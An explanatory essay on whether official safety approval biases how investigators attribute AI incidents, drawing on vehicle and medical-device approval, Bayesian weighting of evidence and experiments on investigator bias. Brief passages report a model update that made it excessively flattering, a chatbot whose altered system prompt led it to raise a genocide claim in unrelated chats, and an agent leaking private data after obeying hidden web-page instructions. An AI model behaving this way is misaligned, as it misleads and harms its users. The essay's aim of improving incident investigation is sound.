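# Safety certification and bias in the investigation of AI incidents

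## Prior approval, incident investigation and the test for bias

When an AI system is involved in a crash, an injury or some other harm, someone has to judge how far each possible cause contributed. This judgement is called attribution, and the possible causes usually include the system, its user, the organisation that deployed it and the conditions at the time. In road transport, medicine and aviation, the system has often passed an official safety check before use. That approval may make people less willing to attribute the harm to the system than the evidence warrants. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with AI. Most of the relevant evidence comes from aircraft, medical devices and workplace accidents, and some of it involves no AI or no prior approval.

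### Forms of prior approval

Prior approval is any decision by an official body or a third party, made before an incident, that a system is safe enough to use. It includes licensing and certification. Certification is a formal finding that a product meets a stated safety standard.

European vehicle regulators use type approval, a procedure in which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant rules (European Union, 2024). The authority examines the type once, and the maker can then sell many copies. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and parts. In April 2026 it approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla system that takes over many driving tasks while the driver watches. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Finland recognised it in November (Vimal, 2026,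 *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). Member states may vote on EU-level approval on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026).

The United States does not require prior approval for cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The law requires them to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA does not certify vehicles, but it has run a programme since 1968 that tests their compliance afterwards. Self-certification is the maker's own declaration, so it falls outside prior approval as defined above. An investigator of an American car crash has no government finding of safety to rely on, although the maker's declaration might have some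 of the same effect.

Common technical rules do not remove this difference, because countries that share a standard can still disagree about who should check that a car meets it, and when. In June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States and the European Union both helped to write it.

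The United States does require approval for medical devices, to a degree that depends on risk. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a high-risk device needs premarket approval from the agency, and its maker must demonstrate independently that it is safe and effective. A device of low to moderate risk needs only clearance, also known as 510(k), for which the FDA must find it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, its "predicate". If no predicate exists, the maker of such a device can file a De Novo request. The lowest-risk devices generally reach the market without any review.

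An investigator should consider which of these processes a device went through. Premarket approval is evidence that the device is safe. Clearance is evidence that it is about as safe as its predicate, so it is roughly as strong as the predicate's own record. Clearance is more than a formality, since the FDA says that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every clearance and the average submission now runs to over 1,000 pages, but the standard is still comparative.

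### What an approval covers, and how AI systems leave it

An approval applies to a particular version of a system and a stated use. It is based on tests under certain conditions and on assumptions about the system's users.

The Dutch decision on Tesla is a good illustration because RDW has published a fair amount about it. The approved use is driver assistance, and RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. The approved version is European, and RDW warns against comparing it one-to-one with Tesla's American software, which differs. As for conditions, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, and compared vehicles that had it with recent Teslas that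 did not. The approval assumes that the driver keeps watching the road and can take the wheel at once. Sensors check this, and the car warns inattentive drivers and eventually locks them out of the system for a time. Approvals of very different products, such as the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, rest on similar assumptions.

The exact limits of the testing are harder for outsiders to learn. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. An investigator may know that the tests included extreme weather but not whether they included black ice at night.

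A brake disc stays within its approval unless somebody alters, neglects or misuses it. An AI system can leave its approval more easily, for example through a software update. RDW has since assessed and approved changes to the Tesla system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, so in that case the approval covered the updated software. Where no authority reviews an update, the system's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and found that it had become excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. No regulator had approved GPT-4o, so the example shows how a modification can change a system's behaviour but does not show anything about approval. The same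 is true of the paper's example from May 2025, in which somebody modified the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who asks only which model was running would miss a change to the system prompt.

New data can have the same effect with no change to the software. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that machine learning finds statistical patterns in training data, and that its guarantees hold when the data in use come from the same distribution. If the data differ even slightly, performance often suffers. Vision systems, for example, can fail to recognise familiar objects in new lighting, from new angles or against new backgrounds. Some systems also go on learning after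 sale, which the paper lists among the features that make causes hard to prove.

Approved systems may also be used in places or for purposes that the tests did not cover. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), set out to assess the Tesla system's safety "particularly in Finnish conditions" before Finland recognised the Dutch approval, which was sensible because that approval rested on tests elsewhere. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that checks before release can also miss adversarial attacks, unexpected behaviour and unforeseen uses. So before giving an approval any weight, an investigator needs to establish that the system in the incident was the one the authority examined, and that it was being used for an approved purpose in conditions like those of the tests.

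### How an investigation proceeds

Aviation has the most settled practice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB document *The Investigative Process* describes a sequence from notification through fact gathering and analysis to a finding of probable cause, a final report and safety recommendations. The board aims to finish in 12 to 24 months. The phases overlap. For example, investigators analyzing engine data may go back to the manufacturer for more.

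Preserving evidence comes first, because lost evidence often can't be recovered. Under NTSB rules (2021), an aircraft's operator must keep the wreckage and all relevant records and recordings until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may disturb the wreckage except to free the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage. Anyone who has to move it should sketch and photograph the original positions where possible.

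For an AI system, the equivalent of aircraft wreckage is mostly data. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to keep technical records of how users interacted with the system, what actions it took, and what changed in its tasks or permissions. They also want organisational records, including design changes after release, the safeguards in place, and who approved what. Some of this is hard to keep, because the company that deploys a system may not be able to monitor everything a user typed into it, and storing user data raises privacy problems. An update can also replace the software involved in an incident before anyone saves a copy, a problem that aircraft wreckage does not present.

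Next the investigators form hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world) into three groups. System factors lie in training and design. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decisions or actions. The researchers borrow this approach from the study of human factors in accidents, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the last mistake back to the organisation behind it.

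Testing a hypothesis means finding evidence that would look different if it were false. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally consults a customer's order history, but sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks its access and it gives generic advice. To the customer, this looks like poor judgement by the model. The record of the agent's requests would separate the two explanations, because a blocked request should appear there only if the limit was the cause. They therefore specify the logs, system documents or tool information that an investigator would need for each group of causes. Public incident databases seldom hold such material, because much of it is sensitive and reporting is voluntary.

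The next step is attribution, and the NTSB may name more than one probable cause. For AI incidents, Sidhu and colleagues find that reporting forms differ in how early they require information about causes. The European Commission's draft template requires only the likely cause at first and leaves root causes to a final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's form includes a question from the outset about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. An early answer helps with triage, but it also puts a provisional explanation on file before anyone has tested it.

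The last step is to recommend changes. The NTSB addresses its recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, companies and local authorities, and then tracks whether they adopt them. If investigators wrongly blame an operator for a system's failure, they will recommend more training, and the fault will remain in every other copy of the system.

### Cause, blame and liability

Finding a cause means identifying what made a difference to the outcome. Assigning blame means saying that somebody should have acted differently. Liability is a legal question about who must pay or answer for the harm.

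Aviation deliberately separates safety investigations from legal proceedings. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The NTSB's rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with no opposing parties. If a case turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. According to an archived NTSB page, litigants cannot use the board's analysis or probable-cause finding as evidence in court.

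Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three sets of rules under which a victim may claim compensation in court. Fault-based liability requires proof that somebody caused the damage negligently or intentionally. Strict liability requires proof only that a risk for which the defendant is responsible has materialised. European product liability requires proof that the product was defective when it went on the market and that the defect caused the damage. The same facts can therefore lead to several legal results. Suppose a car hits a stationary lorry because the car fails to brake and its driver is looking at a phone. The driver may be negligent, and the maker's liability may depend on whether the car's failure to brake counts as a defect.

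An approval can lead an investigator to confuse blame with cause. When RDW says that the driver "remains responsible", it states a duty. That duty is a reason to blame a driver who looks away, and perhaps to hold the driver liable, but it does not explain why the car failed to brake.

### The suspected bias

The hypothesis is that prior approval makes people less likely to attribute an incident to the system, and that this shift is larger than the approval justifies as evidence. The effect would depend on who is judging.

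An investigator who knows that a system has passed its tests may begin with what the operator did. Ambiguous traces then look like signs of misuse, and the inquiry may end before anyone examines the software.

Operators such as hospitals, airlines or fleet companies usually act before any outside investigator arrives. They decide what to save, how to describe the event and whether to keep using the system. An operator who trusts the approval may retrain the staff and never ask the maker for the logs. The bias would then leave a gap in the evidence that later investigators would not notice.

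A regulator that investigates a system it approved is also judging its own earlier decision. It might ask for stronger proof before reopening the matter than it would for a product it had never reviewed. The FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, 84% of them in 2012 or later, which is some evidence that regulators are willing to revise approvals over the years. But these figures do not show how the agency reads the first reports of a particular failure.

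The hypothesis draws on two older ideas from psychology. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust an initial number or opinion too little when evidence arrives. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Either could lead to certification anchoring, a convenient label, though not an established term, for giving prior approval more weight in attribution than it deserves.

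A run of "operator error" findings about approved systems would not establish that prior approval biased the investigations. Human-error bias, the tendency to attribute events to people more readily than to equipment, occurs whether or not anyone approved the equipment. Sometimes the operator did err, for instance through automation bias, which is relying on an automated system's output instead of doing one's own checking.

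### How much weight approval deserves

Prior approval is evidence against a fault in the system. If testing removes dangerous faults, they cause a smaller share of the incidents that remain, and an investigator who ignored this would also be making a mistake. A small calculation shows how much weight it is reasonable to give approval.

Suppose that an incident can only be explained by a system fault or an operator error, and that the two would be equally likely without any approval, so the odds of a system fault are 1:1. Suppose also that approval testing cuts dangerous system faults tenfold and leaves operator errors as common as before. The odds of a system fault then fall to 1:10, so an investigator of an approved system should start from a probability of one in eleven, or about 9%.

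The investigator then weighs the logs by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose log entries like these are 20 times more probable after a system fault than after an operator error. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:10 by 20 gives 20:10, or 2:1, so the probability of a system fault rises to 67%. The system is now the more likely cause, even though the investigator gave the approval its full weight. With these numbers, any evidence with a ratio above 10 outweighs the approval.

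The table gives this result, the result for an unapproved system, and three ways of going wrong.

| Reasoning | Odds before the logs | Ratio for the logs | Odds after | System fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 1:1 | 20 | 20:1 | 95% |
| Approval and logs each count in full | 1:10 | 20 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Logs discounted because the system passed its tests | 1:10 | 2 | 1:5 | 17% |
| Inquiry stops at the first operator error, logs unread | 1:10 | none | 1:10 | 9% |
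| Approval credited for conditions it never tested | 1:10 (should be 1:1) | 20 | 2:1 (should be 20:1) | 67% (should be 95%) |

The investigator who arrives at 17% has counted the approval twice. The approval had already lowered the starting odds from 1:1 to 1:10. The investigator then used it again, reasoning that the logs probably mislead because the system passed its tests, and so reduced the ratio from 20 to 2. This is confirmation bias in the reading of evidence. The one respectable defence is that testing might remove exactly those faults that leave clear traces, in which case a log of this kind would point less strongly to a fault in an approved system than in an untested one. An investigator who relies on this defence should be able to support its claim about which faults survive testing.

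Stopping early is a different failure. Operators make small mistakes on many days when nothing goes wrong, so a slip may be about as probable under either explanation, in which case finding one barely changes the odds. The 9% is correct given the evidence the investigator has read, but the investigator was wrong to close the file before reading the most informative evidence.

The last row covers an incident in conditions outside the tests. If nothing else suggests that the testing made the system safer in those conditions, the tenfold reduction does not apply, so the odds should start at 1:1 and the same logs should raise them to 20:1. If the conditions partly resemble those tested, a smaller reduction applies. A threefold reduction, for example, would give odds of 20:3, or 87%.

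This calculation depends on the size of the reduction, which hardly anyone knows in practice. The tenfold figure is invented. In April RDW described the Tesla system, with its driver monitoring, as safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, it used the phrase "at least as safe as". Neither description gives investigators a number they could use in the calculation.

Experience after approval can help. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and by June it cited about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If incidents arise independently and at a steady rate, a clean record over that distance makes a true rate above about one per 8 million kilometres unlikely, at the 95% confidence level. But RDW does not define "relevant". If the term excludes crashes that the driver should have prevented, the clean record depends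 on earlier attributions to drivers, so it cannot independently support the next one.

The example also simplifies by allowing only two explanations, which makes evidence for one automatically evidence against the other. Real incidents often have several joint causes. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading hidden instructions on a web page. Both the malicious page and a design that failed to filter what the agent read were causes. Joint causes are especially clear in systems that work under human supervision, because the supervisor's task is to catch the system's mistakes, and an "operator error" may consist of failing to catch one. If a crash requires both a missed obstacle and an inattentive driver, proof that the driver was inattentive does not clear the system. The useful question is then how much each factor contributed and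 which of them somebody can change.

### The test for bias

Certification anchoring is hard to see in a finished report, because justified and unjustified deference to an approval can be worded the same way. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether investigators would have reached the same finding from the same evidence if nobody had approved the system.

In the example, a careful investigator puts the probability of a system fault at 95% without approval and 67% with it, so the system is the more likely cause either way. The investigator who discounted the logs arrives at 17% and names the operator as the cause. Approval has reversed this second investigator's finding, and no test result explains the change.

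However, a different finding does not prove bias. If the ratio from the logs were 5 instead of 20, the probability would be 83% for an unapproved system and 33% for an approved one, and both investigators would have reasoned correctly. When the answer to the question is no, somebody still has to check whether the approval justifies the difference, given the version it covered, the test conditions and the faults the tests could detect. The question can also fail to reveal an error. An investigator who credits approval for untested conditions still names the system, but with 67% confidence when 95% was right. Only comparing confidence as well as findings would reveal that mistake.

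The same question applies to the search for evidence. If the system had never passed a test and the odds were even, would the investigator still have stopped looking after finding the operator's slip, and would the operator have saved the logs?

Whether prior approval biased the investigation of any single accident is a matter of judgement, because the same accident can't be investigated both with and without that approval. Researchers can get closer to an answer through experiments, by giving comparable groups the same case file and telling only one group that the system had been approved.

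## Experiments with workplace accident investigators

The psychologist Carla MacLean has run experiments of roughly this kind with people who investigate accidents at work. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave all participants the same accident to investigate, but first told some that a worker had a poor safety record and others that a tyre did. The accident involved no AI and the materials mentioned no prior approval, so the results bear on certification only by analogy. They still deserve attention because some of the participants were professionals. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) later published the research as *Investigating Industrial Investigation* in Law and Human Behavior.

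### What investigators know before they start

MacLean began with an online survey of 169 industrial investigators across Canada, half of whom had at least 11 years' experience. Organisations mostly assign investigations to their own managers, supervisors and safety staff. Of the 153 investigators who answered a question about what they know before they begin, 86% said they typically know the job involved in the accident, 76% the equipment and 70% the people.

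Most of them considered this an advantage. Asked who would investigate best, 86% chose somebody who knows the people, equipment or job, or at least has some idea of them. In written comments, they more often described prior knowledge as a help than a hindrance in gathering information (91 comments to 22) and interpreting it (68 to 32), but more often as a hindrance in deciding the cause (39 to 12). MacLean suggests that investigators hear about their decisions mainly when these turn out badly. If an investigator names the wrong cause and no similar accident follows, nobody discovers the mistake.

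These are volunteers' opinions, and they can't settle whether prior knowledge helps. But they suggest that an investigator who knows nothing about the equipment would be unusual.

### The tyre experiment

Each participant played an investigator at a computer. They first read two safety reports, one on a "tire man", who changes tyres on trucks, and one on a tyre. One report was negative and the other neutral. Each gave a record of accidents and near misses and a score on a safety performance measure. As a supposed warm-up, participants then read about an accident and explained in writing how the worker or tyre with the negative report could have caused it.

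In the main investigation, a worker replaces a tyre on a truck and fills it with air. As he reaches to shut off the air valve, the tyre explodes and injures a bystander. MacLean intended the initial evidence to implicate the worker and the tyre equally. Participants divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. They then received two new pieces of evidence, which had proved about equally strong in a pilot test. One pointed mostly to the worker, who might have chosen a tyre too small for the rim, and the other pointed mostly to the tyre. Participants then divided the cause again.

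MacLean ran the experiment with 153 undergraduates and then with 39 professional investigators. In both studies, she randomly assigned some participants to take a short training session on bias before reading about the explosion. The table shows the average shares of cause for each group. Participants attributed the remainder to other factors.

| Participants | Bad report on | Training | First division (worker / tyre) | Second division (worker / tyre) |
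|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Worker | No | 67% / 24% | 65% / 30% |
| Students | Worker | Yes | 55% / 30% | 43% / 47% |
| Students | Tyre | No | 38% / 55% | 46% / 48% |
| Students | Tyre | Yes | 34% / 55% | 60% / 33% |
| 12 professionals | Worker | No | 69% / 16% | 61% / 20% |
| 6 professionals | Worker | Yes | 32% / 32% | 35% / 34% |
| 11 professionals | Tyre | No | 26% / 51% | 45% / 36% |
| 10 professionals | Tyre | Yes | 41% / 29% | 53% / 23% |

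The bad reports influenced the students. Across both divisions, with trained and untrained students combined, those who had read about an unsafe worker attributed 58% of the cause to the worker and 32% to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre attributed 43% to the worker and 48% to the tyre.

At first, the reports influenced untrained professionals even more than untrained students. The professionals attributed 69% of the cause to the worker after a bad report on the worker and 26% after a bad report on the tyre, a difference of 42 points, compared with 29 points for the students. The new evidence reduced the professionals' difference to 16 points. Across all 39 professionals, the reports no longer had a statistically significant effect the second time they divided the cause, although a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

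### How much of the shift was bias

MacLean treated the safety reports as irrelevant to the cause of the explosion, so she counted any shift towards the worker or tyre with the bad report as bias. That seems too strict, because a worker who has often caused accidents is more likely than others to have caused this one. Similarly, an approval is some evidence against a system fault. Part of the shift was probably reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

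In the warm-up, participants had already argued in writing that this worker or tyre caused an accident, and people may stick to a position they have argued for. The version for professionals encouraged this more strongly. Several professionals in the pilot test had objected that they knew too little to name a cause, so MacLean told the later ones to imagine that a thorough investigation had clearly shown the worker or the tyre to be at fault. The results therefore combine the effect of a bad record with the effect of having already reached a verdict.

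MacLean also looked for confirmation bias in how participants interpreted the new evidence. Participants rated how well each piece supported their original view, on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral and 7 meant supportive. Students gave the evidence against the worker an average of 5.7 and the evidence against the tyre 6.4. Professionals gave both about 6. Whichever report they had read, both groups saw both pieces of evidence as mild support for their original view, even though the two pieces pointed to different causes. MacLean considers this a sign of confirmation bias. The ratings could also be reasonable, because most participants had blamed both the worker and the tyre to some extent, and evidence against either one would support part of that view.

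Nearly all the students said that the bad report had affected their judgement, and on average both students and professionals thought it had helped them slightly. Asking investigators whether an approval distorted their findings may therefore reveal little, since they could admit that it influenced them and still consider it useful.

### The lean towards human error

Participants tended to blame the worker regardless of what they had read beforehand. Across both divisions, professionals attributed 45% of the cause to the worker and 30% to the tyre, while students attributed 51% and 40%. MacLean attributes this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. If so, this error is one source of human-error bias.

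Her design could not measure this lean cleanly, because every participant had read a negative report about something. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) tried to measure it by asking professionals and students to divide the cause of an event between a worker and a tyre. The summary of the event implicated both equally. The researchers also added data from two earlier studies that had used the same summary. The effect size, which compares a difference between averages with the spread of individual answers, was 0.97 for professionals, or about one standard deviation, and 0.32 for students. The professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective.

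Professionals might have a good reason to lean this way. If workers cause most accidents, an experienced investigator should start by suspecting the worker. MacLean cites an estimate that human error directly causes 70% of industrial incidents. But she points out that such figures probably come from investigators' own reports. If those investigators blame workers too readily, the statistics will seem to justify the next investigator in doing the same.

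The 2010 experiment may also have exaggerated the professionals' lean. In the pilot test, professionals had named underlying causes such as poor supervision and lack of training. MacLean then told participants to consider only direct causes, such as a worker's actions or faulty equipment. An investigator who thought bad supervision had led the worker to make a mistake could record only the mistake. MacLean acknowledges this limitation.

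Human-error bias may also have interacted with the safety reports. MacLean suggests that a bad report on the worker reinforced this bias and a bad report on the tyre counteracted it, which would explain why students divided the cause more evenly when the tyre had the bad report. Approval of the equipment would presumably reinforce the bias.

### Training against bias

MacLean's training, which she called "tunnel vision education", was a slide show about confirmation bias, known to legal writers as tunnel vision. Two invented cases followed. In one, an investigator blames a worker with personal problems for leaving a cart's emergency brake off, when in fact the brake tended to slip. In the other, an investigator blames worn screws for a collapsed scaffold, when in fact a worker had put the screws into weak plywood. The slides advised participants to be aware of their preconceptions and to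 consider other explanations, and participants took a quiz to check that they had understood.

The training helped participants who had read about an unsafe worker. Trained students in that group divided the cause almost evenly by the second time they divided it, and trained professionals did so from the start. In both studies, trained participants also wanted more information before deciding on a cause.

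The training backfired among students who had read about an unsafe tyre. The second time they divided up the cause, trained students put 60% on the worker and 33% on the tyre, while untrained students who had also read about the unsafe tyre divided it about evenly. MacLean suggests that the training led students to correct for the influence they knew about, the bad report on the tyre, but not for their general tendency to blame people. The results for trained professionals leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

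If MacLean is right, a warning about one bias can increase the total error when another bias has been offsetting it. The training also seems to have changed participants' attitudes more than their methods. When asked what could have caused the accident, trained participants did not suggest significantly more causes than untrained ones.

The evidence on professionals is limited because only six of them took the training after reading about an unsafe worker. They gave the worker an average of 32% in the first division, but the group was so small and its answers so varied that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 54%. MacLean also excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the training. Untrained participants took no such quiz, so the trained groups may have been more attentive to begin with. Everyone used the training within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether its effect would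 last until an investigator's next case.

The later paper *Investigating Workplace Investigators* (MacLean and Schael, 2026) tested a more specific remedy. Professionals and students received biasing background information and then a witness statement that mixed opinions with potential facts. Some participants separated the opinions from the potential facts before judging the statement and the likely causes, and others did so afterwards. Those who separated them first mistook fewer opinions for facts, but their judgements about cause were no different. Another approach is to hide the background information from investigators altogether, so that they do not have to correct for it themselves.

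Longer professional training might do more than a slide show. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people, including 41 patient safety experts, three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation. They varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants rated the staff's responsibility at an average of 3.25 out of 5 when the patient died and 2.99 when there was little or no harm. This is outcome bias, since the staff had done the same things in each version.

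The experts held staff less responsible overall than the public or other healthcare workers did. Lea and colleagues also conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it, but their figures support this conclusion less well. When the patient died, the share who recommended punishing staff rose from 15% to 24% among experts and from 25% to 34% among the public, an increase of about 9 percentage points in both groups.

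This contrasts with MacLean and Dror's finding that professionals were more inclined than students to blame the worker. The studies asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The difference may arise because patient-safety experts learn to look for faults in the system, while experience of workplace investigations strengthens the habit of blaming people.

### The influence of a trusted source

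An approval also carries the authority of whoever issued it. MacLean and Surveer Boparai tested whether the source of a suggestion matters to investigators (*Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2024). Forty professional investigators read about a fatal accident in which a logging boat took on water and sank. Two fictional officers, one with a background in industry and the other in public safety, each proposed a next step. The researchers considered the two steps equally good and switched which officer proposed which step for half of the participants.

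The researchers expected investigators to prefer the officer whose background matched their own. Instead, 26 chose the industry officer's proposal and 14 chose the public safety officer's, regardless of their backgrounds. In discussions afterwards, the investigators explained that colleagues from industry had considerable credibility in the team because they understood work systems well.

This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the source made no difference, and because the explanation came after the result. It is also not obviously a mistake to follow the better-informed colleague when two proposals seem equally good. To show that trust in a source does harm, researchers would have to make the trusted officer's proposal the worse one.

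### From an unsafe record to a certificate

None of these experiments varied whether the equipment had official approval. MacLean's reports described a worker or a tyre as unsafe or as neither safe nor unsafe, but never as safe. Her results apply to certification only if a good report shifts blame away from equipment as a bad report shifts it towards equipment.

This assumption has some merit. The safety performance score in MacLean's reports was a little like the result of an official test, and the reports influenced professionals as well as students. Investigators who suspect equipment more when it scores badly may well suspect it less when it scores well.

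However, a certificate could have a much smaller effect than those in MacLean's experiments. A bad record suggests a particular explanation, since a tyre with a history of accidents may have failed again, whereas a certificate can only make one possible explanation seem less likely. Certificates are also common, so investigators may pay them less attention than a bad safety report. The effect could also be larger if investigators trust the issuing authority.

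An approval might do most of its harm by discouraging investigators from examining the system at all, and MacLean's experiments provide the least evidence about this. She asked participants how they would divide their requests for further information between the worker, the tyre and other matters, and found no clear sign that the bad reports affected their answers, which is mild evidence against an effect on the search. However, everyone received the same two pieces of evidence whatever they asked for, and nobody had to pay for a test or decide when to stop. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, made a similar criticism of earlier research on bias, because real investigators have to choose what information to acquire as well as interpret it. They developed simulated investigations to address this.

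Researchers testing for certification anchoring could use the same method and let investigators decide which records to request and when to close the case. The researchers would also need to tell investigators who learn of an approval how many dangerous faults the official test usually catches. Without that information, the study could measure how much the approval shifted blame, but not whether the shift was too large.

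## Experiments on safety labels, automated advice and blame

Unlike MacLean, some researchers have told participants that an AI system was certified or approved, but they mostly measured trust. Researchers who study blame have asked people to judge a human and an automated system that failed together, without varying whether the system was approved. Anyone who wants to know how approval affects blame has to combine the two kinds of result. Automation bias is a likely link between them, because people who trust a system may stop checking it.

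### Certification labels and trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a system's output without checking it. Some researchers measure reliance by how often users agree with wrong outputs, according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). Studies of certification labels have usually only asked people how much they trust the system.

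Two studies of whether certification labels increase trust in AI had conflicting results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust in it and willingness to use it, for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

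One possible explanation is that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea as a tipping point. The idea comes from research on websites. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) found that certification did not make people more likely to register with a site that was already trustworthy enough. If the same applies to AI, approval should matter most for an unfamiliar product from an unknown maker, and when people respect the authority that gave the approval.

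Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, came closer to measuring reliance by asking people how much money they would hand over. They recruited 520 people in Germany, who imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers. Three were robo-advisers, AI systems that invest on a client's behalf. The first came with no information about its quality. The second had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The third had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Here, the property was that the program respects the client's wishes about risk. The fourth adviser was a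 human with a professional certificate.

| Adviser | Participants | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. The paper's full title ends with the question of whether verification is "yet decisive for investment behavior", and the experiment doesn't show that it is. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified robo-adviser than with the unlabelled one, but many people chose round sums, so a few different choices could change the median a lot. The differences between the three averages were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.54),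 and a second test that doesn't depend on averages had the same result. A real effect is still possible, because the sums varied so widely that people could plausibly invest anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more on average with the verified robo-adviser than with the unlabelled one.

The labels did make one difference: participants with the verified robo-adviser felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked and what its limits were than participants with the unlabelled one (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). Most of them had probably learned little about how it worked, since the researchers describe the proofs used for such verification as incomprehensible to non-experts. A feeling of understanding could be risky for an operator if it took the place of checking.

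The researchers then told half the participants that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at an average of 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 among those told of a loss. The researchers had expected a failure to damage trust more when the adviser had a certificate or a proof, because participants would have expected more of it, but the results did not clearly support this.

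There are two reasons to be cautious about the failure to find an effect of certification. The money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by trusting the wrong adviser. The description of the certified robo-adviser also warned that certification did not guarantee that it worked correctly. The warning was accurate, but few real labels carry one, and it may have cancelled much of the certificate's effect.

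Studies of medical AI have found clearer effects. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight ways, including whether they mentioned regulatory approval. Mentioning approval made patients 19 percentage points more likely to pick that version of the app as the one they trusted more, the largest effect of any item, and 13 points more likely to pick it as the one they would prefer to use. In a second experiment, patients rated labels one at a time. Those who saw a mention of approval had fewer doubts about the app and less desire for a second opinion.

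Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash. FDA approval made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious private hospital group, also added 11 points. The presence of a clinician added 18 points. A system that performed better than a specialist added 32 points compared with one that performed worse than a general practitioner.

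In the first study, approval increased patients' trust slightly more than high performance did, but had slightly less effect on whether they chose the device. In the second, performance mattered far more than approval. These rankings depend largely on how good and how bad the researchers made the alternatives. More importantly, approval still had an effect when participants knew how well the system performed. That could be reasonable, since approval may cover things an accuracy figure leaves out, such as manufacturing quality.

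The format probably explains part of the contrast with the robo-adviser experiment. A patient who compares two labels side by side notices that only one mentions approval, whereas each of Tausch's participants saw only one adviser. Investigators also usually have only one system to examine, but they know that some products legally require approval, and they may give it more weight than bank customers do.

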